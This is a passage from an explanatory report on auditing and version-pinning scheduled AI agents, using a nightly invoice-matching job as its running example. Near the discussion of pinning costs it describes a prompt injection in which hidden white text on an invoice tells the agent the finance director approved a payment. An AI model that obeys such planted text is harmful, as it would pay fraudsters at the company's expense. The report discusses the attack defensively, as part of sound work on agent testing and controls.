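The company can detect a change from nightly totals if it looks at enough of them. Suppose the agent lists an average of 15 exceptions a night, and chance alone moves the number up or down by about four. After an update, the average falls to 12 because the agent now accepts some amounts it used to question. A single night with 12 exceptions is not unusual. But two 30-night averages typically differ by only about one by chance, so a fall of three would stand out. Somebody would still have to rule out that the suppliers had become more careful. Over those 30 nights, the agent would have posted about 90 invoices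 that it should have listed.

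## What can an auditor check a prompt against?

An auditor who finds one of those 90 invoices in the ledger has to decide whether posting it was an error. If it is the €1,012 invoice for the €1,000 order, posting it was an error under the script's rule, but the agent's prompt allows "small differences". No document at the company specifies whether €12 counts as one, though the accounts department may feel sure that the agent got it wrong.

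### What code gives an auditor

An auditor can follow the script's four branches and work out what it will do for any combination of order number, supplier and amount, including combinations that have never appeared on an invoice.

A change to the script shows up as changed lines. Most programmers keep their code in a version control system, which stores every version with its author and date. If someone doubles the tolerance, the system displays this:

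```
- elif abs(inv.total - po.total) > 0.01 * po.total:
+ elif abs(inv.total - po.total) > 0.02 * po.total:
```

The minus sign marks the old line and the plus sign marks the new one. Without running the script, the auditor can work out that it will now post invoices that differ from the order by more than 1% and up to 2%, and that it will treat all others as before.

An auditor can also ask an engineer to rerun the job as it stood in March to find out why an invoice went to the exceptions list that month.

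However, code may not do what the company wanted. The invoice script loads the open orders only once, at the start, so if a supplier sends two €1,000 invoices on the same day for the same €1,000 order, both pass all three tests. Unless the ledger software rejects one, the script posts €2,000. The auditor can find this fault by reading the code, even if it has never happened, but needs some statement of the company's policy to recognise it as a fault. An agent's prompt is harder to check this way because it often has to serve as both the code and the policy.

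### What one sentence leaves open

The invoice prompt contains the sentence "Match each one to its purchase order, allowing for small differences in the amount." To follow it, the model has to make at least eight choices that the prompt doesn't specify.

| Question | What the script does | What the agent might do |
|---|---|---|
| How large is a small difference? | Accepts up to 1% of the order | Accept 1%, 2% or anything under €20 |
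| Does the limit apply to invoices that are too low? | Yes | Accept any undercharge, since it favours the company |
| Must the supplier on the invoice match the order? | Yes | Rely on the order number alone |
| What if the order number is missing? | Lists the invoice | Look for an order with the same supplier and a similar amount |
| What if two invoices name the same order? | Posts both if each amount fits | Post both, post the first or list both |
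| What if the invoice is in dollars and the order in euros? | Compares the bare numbers | Convert at today's rate, or at the rate on the day of the order |
| What if single items differ but the totals agree? | Posts the invoice | Compare item by item and list the invoice |
| What if a supplier is slightly over every time? | Posts each invoice within 1% | Notice the pattern and list them, or accept each one |

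An auditor can read every rule the script follows in its code, including bad ones such as the bug that compares dollars with euros. The missing supplier check could be the most expensive gap in the prompt, because a fraudster who learns a valid order number could send an invoice in another company's name. A capable model would probably notice, but the prompt has no instruction to check for this.

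The job's owner could write the answers to all eight questions into the prompt. Runs would then probably vary less, as they did on the clearer tasks in Yagubyan's experiment. But the model would still have to apply each answer correctly every night, and suppliers would keep sending invoices that nobody had anticipated. The script sends any such invoice down one of its four branches, and the auditor can tell which one.

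GitHub tells its users to concentrate on goals and desired outputs "rather than perfect prompts", which is almost the opposite of what an auditor would want. It gives "Improve the software" as an example of a very general instruction. Such an instruction can work in a software project where a person reviews every proposed change, but an auditor could hardly show that any run had violated it.

### A trace describes one run

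The trace for 3 December may show that the agent opened invoice 881 and order 4471, compared the amounts and posted €1,012. The trace is good evidence of what happened that night, but it isn't a rule the agent must follow on 4 December, because the next session starts without the trace and the agent may act differently.

Collecting more traces doesn't produce a rule either. Suppose that over a month, on orders of €1,000, the agent posted invoices that were €4, €7 and €12 over, and listed one that was €40 over. These decisions fit a limit of €15, a limit of 3%, or no stable limit, so the auditor can't tell whether the agent would post an invoice that was €25 over.

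*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) nevertheless argues that companies should build their testing on traces, since any agent can produce them and many failures are visible nowhere else. If the invoice agent skips the supplier check on a night when all the suppliers happen to be right, the ledger will be correct and only the trace will show the missing step. The main obstacle is volume, because a long task can produce a trace of more than 100,000 tokens, most of which has nothing to do with a given failure. The paper adds that developers often read traces to find a fault but rarely turn what they learn into an automatic check.

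A trace may also contain the agent's stated reasons, which are weaker evidence than the tool calls. Pan and colleagues contrast language models with expert systems, an older kind of AI that followed written rules anyone could inspect. A language model generates its reasoning as text, which can be "unfaithful to the process that produced the conclusion" even when the conclusion is correct.

Suppose the agent writes that it accepted the extra €12 because it was a freight charge. The auditor can look for a freight charge on the invoice. If there is none, the explanation is false, but finding one doesn't prove the explanation, because the agent might have accepted the €12 anyway. The auditor can learn more by deleting the word "freight" from a copy of the invoice, leaving the total alone, and running the agent several times on both versions. If it accepts the €12 equally often, freight probably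 wasn't the reason.

### Versioned prompts and lock files

A company can at least put the prompt under version control. GitHub's Agentic Workflows compiles the user's file of settings and instructions into a lock file, which GitHub's automation system runs. The user stores both files with the project's code, and GitHub advises treating the instructions as code and reviewing each change.

The settings are the more useful part for an auditor because ordinary software enforces their limits, whatever the model outputs. A similar file for the invoice job could prove that on 3 December the agent was able to propose ledger entries but not to change a supplier's bank details.

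An auditor can use the stored prompt to confirm which words were in force that night and who wrote them, but not to predict what a change of wording will do. If someone replaces "small differences" with "minor differences", version control shows one changed word, but nobody can calculate from that which invoices the agent will now treat differently. The lock file also can't contain the model itself.

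### Written properties

A property is a statement that must hold for every correct run, whatever steps the agent takes. The postconditions in the nightly check are properties, and the check shows whether last night's run broke any of them. A company can also test properties in advance through property-based testing. A program generates many inputs, including odd ones such as invoices with negative totals, runs the job on a test copy and looks for violations. One violation proves that the agent can break the rule. A clean result from an agent is weaker evidence, because the same invoice might produce a violation on the next run.

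Some properties are also too easy to satisfy. An agent that posted nothing and listed all 200 invoices as exceptions would meet all four postconditions. To rule this out, the company would have to require the agent to post every invoice that passes the script's three tests.

### Metamorphic tests

For many invoices the company may not know the right answer in advance. Programmers call this the oracle problem, and Huo and colleagues consider it especially severe for agents, because several different results may be acceptable. A metamorphic test gets around it by comparing two runs. The tester changes the input in a way that should have a known effect on the result:

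- Shuffle the invoices. The ledger must end up with the same entries.
- Add an unrelated invoice. The decisions on the other 200 must stay the same.
- Raise a difference from €12 to €20. If the agent listed the first invoice, it must also list the second.
- Multiply all the amounts by ten. The decisions must stay the same if the tolerance is a percentage.

The last test would help show how the agent interprets "small". If it posts €1,012 against €1,000 but lists €10,120 against €10,000, it is probably measuring the difference in euros rather than as a percentage.

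One failed comparison proves a fault in a script, but with an agent it may only reflect run-to-run variance. If the agent posts the €1,012 invoice 73% of the time and lists it 27% of the time, as in the earlier example, two runs on the same input will disagree 39% of the time (2 × 0.73 × 0.27). The tester therefore has to run both versions of the input repeatedly and compare how often each result occurs. If the agent lists the invoice in 13 of 50 runs with the original order and in 30 of 50 after shuffling, the order almost certainly matters. If the rates are similar, the disagreement comes from variance, which is also a defect in a job that posts to a ledger.

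These tests can't detect an error that the agent makes every time. If it always compares a pre-tax total with a total that includes tax, it will make the same mistake on the shuffled invoices.

There is also no agreement on how much testing an agent needs. Four invoices, one for each branch, run every decision in the script at least once, and programmers have standard measures for this kind of coverage. Huo and colleagues report that agent testing has no widely accepted equivalent, so developers set their own thresholds. An auditor given a list of 50 passed tests has no standard for judging whether 50 is enough.

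### A decision log

The company can also make the ledger tool write one short entry for every invoice:

```
date        2026-12-03
invoice     881     supplier 207    total 1012.00
order       4471    supplier 207    total 1000.00
difference  12.00 (1.2%)
outcome     posted
rule        none
reason      "Small difference, probably freight"
```

Ordinary code fills in the figures and the outcome in the log. The agent supplies the reason and has to name the approved rule it applied, or write "none". The log proves what happened to each invoice and what the amounts were at the time, and an accountant can read it much faster than a trace. The agent's reason is weak evidence, like any other explanation it gives.

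The entries marked "none" are the most valuable, because they record decisions that no company document covers. An accountant can review them once a week and approve or reverse each one. If a kind of case recurs, as with part deliveries, the company can write a rule for it. Until it does, the log, like a trace, doesn't constrain what the agent does.

### Logging under the EU AI Act

As adopted in 2024, the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically. The high-risk rules don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July and postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices. In *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), the law firm Lewis Silkin calls the postponement the most consequential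 of the amendments.

The invoice agent would almost certainly fall outside both groups. Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act Digital Omnibus* gives hiring, credit scoring, biometric identification, access to education, border control and law enforcement as examples of Annex III uses. Matching suppliers' bills to orders doesn't resemble any of them. The agent also isn't a safety component of a product, because under the amending regulation a system intended only for automation or efficiency has no safety function. The Act's logging rule therefore wouldn't cover the job, even after 2027.

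The high-risk rules would cover a scheduled agent that ranked job applicants every night. If the employer put it into service before 2 December 2027, though, the rules would apply only once its design changed significantly after that date. Systems for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. The design condition is hard to apply to an agent whose provider may replace the model at any time, because the provision doesn't settle whether a new model under the same name counts as a significant change.

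### Controls over financial reporting

The invoice agent is much more likely to fall under accounting rules. In the United States, the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) oversees the auditors of listed companies. Its standard *AS 2201* sets out how auditors examine a company's internal control over financial reporting, meaning the procedures that keep its accounts reliable. Among other things, these controls must give reasonable assurance that the company spends money only as its management has authorised, which is the purpose of matching invoices to orders. The agent would come under the standard if the company needs such an audit, for example because its shares trade in the US, and if the invoices are large enough in total to affect its accounts.

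The standard allows a shortcut for scripts, called benchmarking. An auditor tests an entirely automated control once and may rely on that test in later years if the control hasn't changed and the company still has effective procedures for changing programs, giving people access to them and operating the computers. The auditor may also need to check the data the control depends on. The PCAOB's example is the table of rates used by a program that calculates interest.

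An auditor could hardly use this shortcut for the agent. The company can prove that its prompt is the same as last year, but not that the model and the harness are. Anthropic's three changes to Claude Code in spring 2026 would each have undermined a claim that the agent was unchanged. The auditor would have to test the agent again on many invoices. If the agent misjudges 1% of them at random, the auditor has to check 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one error (1 − 0.99²⁹⁹ = 0.95). The result would apply only to the version of the agent that handled those invoices.

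Under the standard, auditors must test a control directly and can't infer that it works from a year of accounts without errors. They also have to distinguish a badly designed control from one that doesn't operate as designed. They can't make that distinction for the €1,012 invoice, because the agent may have applied "small differences" badly, or the instruction may have been too vague to count as a design.

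If an outside company's services form part of the accounting system, the auditor must also consider that company's controls and ask management about changes there. An auditor might well apply this to an AI provider, but management could only report the changes it had heard about. Auditors also have a newer reason to ask, because amended standards on audit evidence emphasise controls over information technology, according to the SEC, the US securities regulator. The amendments apply to financial years that began on or after 15 December 2025.

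Banks have separate guidance on the risks of the models they use. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, which three US agencies issued together in April 2026, covers neither version of the invoice job. It excludes deterministic, rule-based software and leaves out generative and agentic AI as too new. In November, one of the three agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, partly filled the gap with a framework for its examiners, OCC's *Super Intelligence* (2026). The framework uses "super intelligence" for what most people call AI.

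This framework covers payments and operations, so it would apply to a bank's own invoice agent, although Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) notes that it creates no enforceable requirements. The framework suggests that a bank document what an agent is and isn't designed to do, which data and systems it may use, what actions it may take and when a person has to review its work. An auditor could check a run against that document. The framework also bases the level of control on the possible damage rather than on how advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafts (OCC, 2026).

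### Human clerks also work from loose instructions

A defender of the agent could reply that accounts departments have always worked like this. A manager tells a new clerk to match the invoices and not to worry about small differences, and auditors have coped with the results for generations. The PCAOB describes internal control as a process that involves human diligence and is subject to "lapses in judgment". If a clerk doesn't have to be deterministic, it seems unfair to require an agent to be.

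The reply is right about determinism, and in some respects an agent is easier to examine than a clerk. It leaves a record of every tool call, and an auditor can give it the same invoice 50 times without earlier runs affecting later ones. But a company that gives a clerk loose instructions also relies on holding the clerk responsible for the work. The company can retrain or dismiss a clerk who keeps making the same mistake, and a clerk who knows this has a reason to ask when in doubt.

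An agent can't take responsibility for its decisions, and Pan and colleagues argue that companies shouldn't treat it as "the accountable control itself". They recommend describing its work as carefully as a junior operator's and restricting its access like an untrusted account's. A named employee then has to answer for the agent's decisions, but it is hard to hold that employee responsible for a change the provider made overnight without telling anyone.

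An auditor can also question a clerk. People often give inaccurate accounts of their own reasons, but the clerk made the decision and can describe other cases. A clerk who tells the auditor "I list anything over €20" will also probably try to stick to that rule. An agent will answer the same question fluently, but if the job opens a fresh session each night, the model can only build its answer from the trace, and the answer won't affect the next run unless someone adds it to the prompt.

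The biggest difference is that clerks don't all change on the same night. In the earlier example, an update made the agent wrongly accept about three invoices a night, or 90 in 30 nights. Suppose five clerks had shared the work equally and one had become equally careless. That clerk would have posted about 18 of those invoices, and the other four would have listed the remaining 72 as exceptions. A supervisor could have noticed that one clerk's exceptions had fallen and the others' hadn't. An update to the agent affects all the invoices at once, so the supervisor has no unchanged worker to compare it with.

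When a clerk's instructions refer to "small differences", companies usually soon set a limit, such as €10, above which the clerk has to ask a supervisor. Many accounting programs enforce this limit. They can hold an agent to it too, and the auditor can read the number in the software's settings.

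## Does pinning the model keep the job the same?

A limit in the accounting software stays the same until somebody edits it. Programmers can make a script almost as stable by pinning, which means fixing the exact version of everything the script depends on. Suppose the invoice script uses a library called `invoice-reader`. The programmer writes a loose requirement, and an installation tool records the version it chose in a lock file:

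```
requirement:  invoice-reader >= 3.0
lock file:    invoice-reader == 3.2.1    sha256: 9f2c41...
```

The requirement allows any version from 3.0 onwards, but the lock file allows only 3.2.1. The code at the end is a checksum, a number calculated from the library's files. If a single character in those files changes, the checksum no longer matches and the installation stops. To pin the operating system and the programming language, programmers use a container, which packages a program together with the software around it. Chauvin and colleagues published their program for monitoring models with a lock file for its Python libraries and a container recipe for the rest.

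A lock file would have kept the old version of the library in place until a programmer chose to install the update that changed how the script reads 03/04. A company that pins a commercial model sends the model's name with each request and relies on the provider to keep running the same model under that name, because the company has no copy of its own to lock.

### Who can pin what

An agent has more parts to pin than a script, and the job's owner controls only some of them. The table compares three ways of running the invoice agent. The hosted job is a Claude Code scheduled task in Anthropic's cloud. The API job uses the company's own harness and a commercial model. The self-hosted job uses the same harness with an open-weight model on the company's own machines.

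| Part | Hosted job | API job | Self-hosted job |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Owner selects it, Anthropic retires it | Owner names it, provider retires it | Owner keeps the file |
| Reasoning effort | Anthropic sets the default | Owner, within the levels the model offers | Owner, within the levels the model offers |
| Harness and system prompt | Anthropic | Owner | Owner |
| Saved prompt | Owner | Owner | Owner |
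| Tool descriptions | Anthropic or the connector's maker | Owner, except for outside connectors | Owner, except for outside connectors |
| Connected services | Their makers | Their makers | Their makers |
| Container | Anthropic supplies it, owner adds a setup script | Owner | Owner |
| Software and chips that run the model | Anthropic | Provider | Owner |

The owner of a hosted job can pick a model for every run and ask for exact library versions in the setup script, but Anthropic controls the harness. When the product was still called routines, Anthropic warned that its behaviour might change during the preview. Anthropic did release dated versions of the API that other programs use to start a run, and promised to keep the two previous versions working. But those versions cover only the request that starts the agent, so the agent's behaviour can still change.

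With an API job, the company can write down nearly everything in one file and store a copy with each trace:

```
model       claude-sonnet-5-5
effort      high
harness     2.4.0
prompt      match_invoices.md, version 17
tools       ledger 1.8, mail 1.2
container   sha256: 51be07...
```

If the agent starts to treat invoices differently, an engineer can compare two of these files before looking for a cause outside the company.

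Some providers also offer a complete agent under a dated name, but pinning that name may not keep every part of the agent the same. Google released a new version of its Antigravity agent on 17 September 2026 and shut down the May version 18 days later. The new version edits a file by replacing selected lines instead of rewriting the whole file, and most of its tools have new names. In November, Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the agent's default model, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a collection of Google's announcements. A customer who had pinned the September agent but not its model would probably have received the new model that day.

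### Aliases and snapshots

A snapshot is a model version that is supposed to stay fixed, and an alias is a name that the provider can point at newer versions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the snapshot was `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` and the alias was `claude-sonnet-4-5`. In *The next generation of Claude Models* (2025), Anthropic said it typically moved an alias within a week of releasing a new snapshot, and recommended the dated snapshot names for production. A nightly job that used an alias could run on one snapshot on Tuesday and another on Wednesday.

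Anthropic has since changed its naming. According to its *Model IDs and versioning*, every model from the 4.6 generation onwards has an undated name that refers to a single snapshot. `claude-sonnet-5-5` is therefore the name of a snapshot, although it looks like the old aliases.

| Name in the request | Type | What happened or will happen to it |
|---|---|---|
| `claude-sonnet-5-5` | Snapshot | Anthropic plans to keep it until at least 28 September 2027 |
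| `claude-sonnet-4-5` | Alias | It ended with its snapshot on 30 November 2026 |
| `gpt-5-2025-08-07` | Snapshot | OpenAI will shut it down on 11 December 2026 |
| `gpt-5` | Alias | It will end on the same day |
| `gemini-flash-latest` | Alias | Google moved it to Gemini 3 Flash in January 2026 and to 3.5 Flash in May |
| `gemini-3.7-flash` | Released as a stable version | Since 8 October 2026, Google has sent its requests to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

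A date in a model's name doesn't guarantee that the model stays the same either. In May 2025, Google redirected `gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25`, its 25 March preview, to a version from 6 May.

The Gemini 3.7 Flash redirection applies to the Gemini API, Google's interface for developers. Google also sells its models through its cloud business, whose *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed 3.7 Flash as supported in mid-November. A company that wants to pin a Gemini model therefore has to check the rules of the service it uses. In *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite retirement date*, a developer found no shutdown date for that model on one service and a date of 20 October 2026 on the other.

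### How long a pinned model lasts

OpenAI promises at least six months' notice before it retires a generally available model, and three months for specialised versions, unless safety or legal reasons require less. Preview models may get only two weeks. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises at least 60 days' notice for public models.

| Model | Start | End | Lifespan | Notice | Requests after the end |
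|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 months | 61 days | Fail |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 months | 61 days | Fail |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 | 16 months | 6 months | Fail |
| GPT-4o, August 2024 version | 6 Aug 2024 | 14 Jan 2027 | 29 months | 3 months | Fail |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 months | 3 months | Fail |
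| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 months | 29 days | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | 8 weeks | Same day | Go to Gemini 3.8 Flash |

(The start dates for Anthropic's and OpenAI's models are the dates in their names. The Gemini dates are for the Gemini API.)

OpenAI gave three months' notice for GPT-4o, half of what it promises in its policy for generally available models. Google wrote on 18 September that its 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would stay available until further notice. It deprecated 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash about six weeks later.

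No job has run on one of these companies' agents for five years, but the Claude models come close enough for an estimate. The first, Claude 1.0, appeared on 14 March 2023, according to endoflife.date, a site that tracks how long software stays available. Suppose a company had started a job on it that day, changed models only when forced to, and each time taken the newest Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-sized model:

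1. Claude 1.0 until 6 November 2024
2. Claude 3.5 Sonnet until 28 October 2025
3. Claude Sonnet 4.5 until 30 November 2026
4. Claude Sonnet 5.5 until 28 September 2027 at the earliest

The company would have made three forced migrations in less than four years, and would probably face a fourth before March 2028, five years after the job began. If its second model had been Claude 3 Haiku, it would have made only two by now, because Anthropic kept that model available until April 2026.

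A rough formula for other providers is

forced migrations in five years ≈ 60 / (lifespan − age at adoption)

with both figures in months. A company that always adopts a new model at once would migrate about four times if models last 14 months (60/14 = 4.3), but only twice if they last as long as GPT-4o (60/29 = 2.1). A cautious company that waits until a 14-month model is six months old gets only eight months of use from it, so it would have to migrate about seven times.

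The formula leaves out the retirement of parts other than the model. OpenAI let customers store prompts on its servers and build agents in a tool called Agent Builder, then set 30 November 2026 as the shutdown date for both. A company that kept its pinned prompt on OpenAI's servers had to move it even if its model was still available.

Scripts face forced upgrades too, for example when an operating system's maker stops supporting an old version. But the old system usually keeps running without support, while a request to a retired Claude model returns an error. Make, a service for building automations, warned its users in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automation using Claude Sonnet 4 or Opus 4 would fail from that day.

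For the invoice job, an error is safer than Google's redirection. If the harness turns the error into a non-zero exit code, the accounts department learns the next morning that no invoices reached the ledger. A redirected job keeps posting invoices, but with a model nobody at the company has tested. Redirection makes more sense for jobs like a daily news summary, where a slightly different result does little harm.

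The company can avoid being surprised by either. OpenAI's list of models that programs can request has an optional field for the shutdown date. The nightly checking program could read it and alert the job's owner 90 days ahead, but the owner still has to read the provider's emails in case the date is missing.

### What can still vary

A pinned model still draws its tokens at random, so the agent will post the €1,012 invoice on some nights and list it on others.

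Owners are also losing the option to pin the temperature. Since 21 October 2026, the newest version of Anthropic's API has rejected any request that sets one. Google deprecated the setting in July. An owner who wants temperature zero may have to stay with an older model, which the provider will retire.

The provider can also change the systems around a pinned model. Anthropic promises not to change a snapshot's weights or configuration, but says it may update the software that distributes requests, the software that picks tokens, and the safety classifiers, which are separate programs that look for dangerous requests. A stricter classifier might block an invoice for pesticides that had passed every month before. Anthropic says updates to these surrounding systems are the most likely cause when a pinned model starts to behave differently. Outside researchers have detected changes at supposedly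 fixed endpoints, which suggests that this happens in practice.

Suppliers, tax rates and connected services also keep changing. Pinning can make these changes harder to handle, because the model learns nothing after its training. If a country changes its sales tax in January, a model from the previous year may treat the correct new amount as an error unless somebody adds the new rate to the prompt. A script that contains the old rate would also need updating, but a programmer could find the rate by searching the code.

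### What pinning costs

A company that pins its harness avoids unwanted changes but misses repairs. For example, on 21 October, version 0.16 of CodeMender, Google's agent for finding and fixing security flaws in code, replaced the quick scan with a slower file-by-file scan as the default. A nightly job pinned to version 0.15 would have kept the quick scan but missed version 0.22, which stopped the program from sending login tokens to addresses outside Google, and version 0.23, which fixed a bug that let some scans fail silently with exit code 0.

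Another CodeMender update changed a setting that users might have thought they had pinned. Version 0.12 raised the size limit for scanned files from 500 KB to 2 MB, including in existing configuration files that contained the old default. A user who had deliberately chosen 500 KB would have needed to pin the program as well as the setting to keep that limit.

An old model may also have weaker defences against prompt injection. For example, a fraudster could hide white text on an invoice's white background, telling the agent that the finance director has approved the payment. Providers can train newer models to resist such attacks better, but a pinned model stays as it was. OpenAI's *Deprecations* uses the word "legacy" for models that no longer receive updates. A payment limit in the ledger software would protect the company whichever model it uses.

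Pinning also delays changes in the agent's behavior until the pinned model retires. If the company kept Claude Sonnet 4.5 until the last day and then switched to Sonnet 5.5, the replacement Anthropic recommended, it skipped Sonnet 4.6 and Sonnet 5. The invoice agent could then change how it handles part deliveries, freight charges and missing order numbers all on the same night.

A larger jump between models can also require changes to the harness. In Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the first step in moving from 3.6 or 3.7 Flash is to change the model name in the request. A company moving from Gemini 2.5 Pro also has to replace its reasoning setting, remove any temperature setting and adapt to stricter checks on tool calls. It can no longer control the format of the model's answer by writing the first words itself.

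*AI Assurance* (Badagi, Sen and colleagues, 2026) advises retesting prompts at every model change, because a prompt that works well with one model may not work with the next. Sixty days is a short time to retest an accounting job, since it may include only one month-end and no year-end, when the unusual invoices arrive. The recommended replacement can also change during the notice period. When developers discussed the end of GPT-5 in *Clarification needed*, OpenAI's recommended replacement was GPT-5.5, but by November it was GPT-6.1 Sol. A company that had tested GPT-5.5 early could still use it, but would have less time before the next retirement.

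An alias spreads the changes over more, smaller steps, but the provider chooses the dates, and a change may arrive before anyone has tested it. A snapshot is better for a job that posts to a ledger, even though the jump is larger, because the company can test the new model first and knows which night the switch will happen. The company can make the jump smaller by moving to each new snapshot once it passes the tests, but then it has to test more often.

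### Running the model yourself

Self-hosting gives a company the same control over a model as it has over a software library. The company downloads the weights of an open-weight model, records their checksum and keeps a copy. Nobody else can then retire the model or replace it under the same name.

Renting an open-weight model from another company doesn't give this protection. Snowflake, a data company, announced in *Cortex model deprecations for May 2026* that it would withdraw two open-weight OpenAI models on 1 May, after which requests for them would fail. Customers could still download the weights and run the models elsewhere, but they had to move the job.

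The company needs suitable hardware. A model's weights take up roughly

memory = number of parameters × bytes per parameter

Google's Gemma 4 31B has about 31 billion parameters, which need about 62 GB at two bytes each. That fits on one of the 80 GB chips that Chauvin and colleagues used, leaving some room for the invoices and the conversation. If the invoice job takes an hour a night, a chip bought only for this job would be idle 96% of the time. Renting one by the hour costs less, but the company then has to get the same type of chip each night, because another type may round differently.

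Somebody also has to maintain the software that runs the model, install security updates and replace broken hardware. These updates can change the agent's behaviour just as a provider's can. But the company chooses when to install them and can go back to the old version if the agent starts to treat invoices differently.

Self-hosted models are also often less capable, since the strongest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google aren't available to download. Suppose a commercial model misjudges 2% of the 15 difficult invoices each night and a self-hosted one misjudges 6%. The self-hosted model would make about 219 more errors a year (15 × 0.04 × 365). In the earlier example, a harmful update caused about 90 wrong postings in a month, so the self-hosted model would make fewer errors overall only if it prevented more than two such months a year. If a self-hosted model handles the invoices equally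 well, the choice depends mainly on the cost of upkeep.

### Drift, variance and the missing specification

Pinning mainly affects drift, one of the three differences between an agent and a script. In a hosted job, pinning keeps the model the same but the provider can still change the harness, so it wouldn't have prevented the Claude Code problems of spring 2026. In an API job, it keeps the harness the same too, and most of the remaining change comes when the provider retires the model, on a date the company usually knows in advance. Self-hosting removes nearly all drift except what comes from outside connectors and the company's own updates.

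Pinning the model does not reduce variation between runs. A company that hosts its own model can make the same input always give the same output by using batch-invariant software, a fixed seed and the same chips. Even then, the agent may treat similar invoices differently.

Pinning doesn't give the agent a specification either, since a phrase like "small differences" is just as vague when the model stays the same. Pinning does make test results useful for longer. If an auditor checks 299 of the agent's invoices and finds no errors, the result remains relevant as long as the pinned parts and the kinds of invoices stay the same. The provider may still change something behind the model's name. If a model lasts 14 months, the auditor would have to repeat the test for almost every annual audit.

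## Can golden runs catch a regression?

A company that has to replace a pinned model can first test the new model on old invoices. It stores a run that an accountant has checked, called a golden run, and has the new model process the same invoices. If the new model does worse, the change is called a regression. The same test can reveal drift in a job that nobody has edited.

### From stored outputs to stored runs

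Golden runs come from a technique for changing old programs that nobody fully understands. Before making a change, the programmer runs the program on a set of inputs and saves the output as the "golden master". After the change, they run it again on the same inputs and compare the outputs. Any difference is either a mistake or the intended effect. If it was intended, the new output becomes the master.

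The invoice script suits this technique. Suppose the company stores the ledger entries and emails for 20 past nights and then raises the tolerance from 1% to 2%. The comparison will list the invoices that the script now posts, and any other difference is a bug. But a golden master records everything the program did, including its mistakes. If the script once matched a dollar invoice to an order in euros and someone later fixes that error, the test will report the fix as a difference.

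Exact comparison doesn't work for agents because several results may be acceptable and, as Yagubyan found, their final messages rarely match word for word. A test that required identical text would fail almost every time, and people would soon stop reading its reports.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) contains test code with looser comparisons. A new run must call the same tools as the golden run, produce final text with a similar meaning, and use at most 20% more tokens. Similarity of meaning is a reasonable test for a research summary, but it would barely distinguish "posted €1,012" from "posted €1,021". Requiring the same tools would also fail an agent that sensibly uses an extra one to open a delivery note. Google's *The Anatomy of Harness Engineering* advises against enforcing a rigid tool sequence on complex tasks, because an unexpected path may be entirely correct. It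 recommends checking the outcome and looking at pass rates over many runs before drawing conclusions from a single run.

### A golden test for the invoice job

1. Freeze the inputs. The company picks ten past nights and saves everything the agent could have read at 02:00 on each: invoices, orders, delivery notes and the ledger. The test also has to give the agent the old date, or it will look for the wrong day's invoices.
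2. Freeze the tools' responses. The tools either return recorded answers or work on a restored copy of the database.
3. Run both versions several times on each night, without access to the real ledger.
4. Compare the end state. Ordinary code checks each invoice against the answer an accountant approved, which may allow more than one result. It ignores the wording of the final message. Tool-sequence similarity can point to runs worth inspecting, for example if the agent has stopped opening delivery notes.
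5. Use a statistical test to decide whether the new version does worse.

### Replaying recorded answers

The less resource-intensive way to keep tool outputs fixed is to replay recorded ones, which *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) calls "mock replay". A new model receives the tool results from a past investigation, and a report compares its observations, inferences and final verdict with the old model's. The paper suggests doing this for 50 stored cases at a time.

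*Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) presents a more flexible system that records each point where an agent calls a model, calls a tool or chooses a route. During a replay, the programmer decides which of these points run live and which return the recorded answer.

One of Chronicle's six test incidents resembles the invoice job. An agent sends a payment in the wrong currency, and the programmer adds a currency check to the payment tool. Chronicle replays the model's faulty request but runs the new tool live, and the test passes if the tool refuses the payment. A simpler test, which also replays the tool's old answer, never runs the new code. In all six incidents, it failed both the faulty version and the repaired one.

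This is a good way to test the code around a model. To test a new model, the company has to run the model live and replay the tools instead. Chawla and Koul simulated the models in their incidents, so their results don't show how well replay works with a real one.

A more basic problem with replay is that the recording only covers the calls the old model made. If a new model opens the delivery note for a half-delivered order, there may be no recorded answer to return. Chronicle stops the replay when the agent calls a replayed tool more or fewer times than before, so a more careful agent can fail the test just like a worse one. It also returns answers in the sequence they were recorded, so a new model that opened the same two orders in reverse would receive the wrong data for each.

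A restored copy of the database avoids both problems, since the tools can return a result for any valid call. The company then needs recorded responses only for outside services, such as exchange rates. This takes more work to set up, but it is the better choice for a job with 200 invoices a night.

### How many runs are enough?

Suppose the agent completes n independent test runs without a failure. The highest failure rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is

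1 − 0.05^(1/n)

At that rate, the agent would have had only a 5% chance of completing all n runs cleanly.

| Runs without a failure | Failure rate could still be |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | 1.0% |

Thirty clean runs may sound reassuring, but an agent with a 9.5% failure rate would fail on about 35 nights a year.

Comparing two versions takes even more runs, because chance affects both results. If p₁ is the old success rate, p₂ the new one and p̄ their average, each version needs

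n = (1.96 × √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.842 × √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)))² / (p₁ − p₂)²

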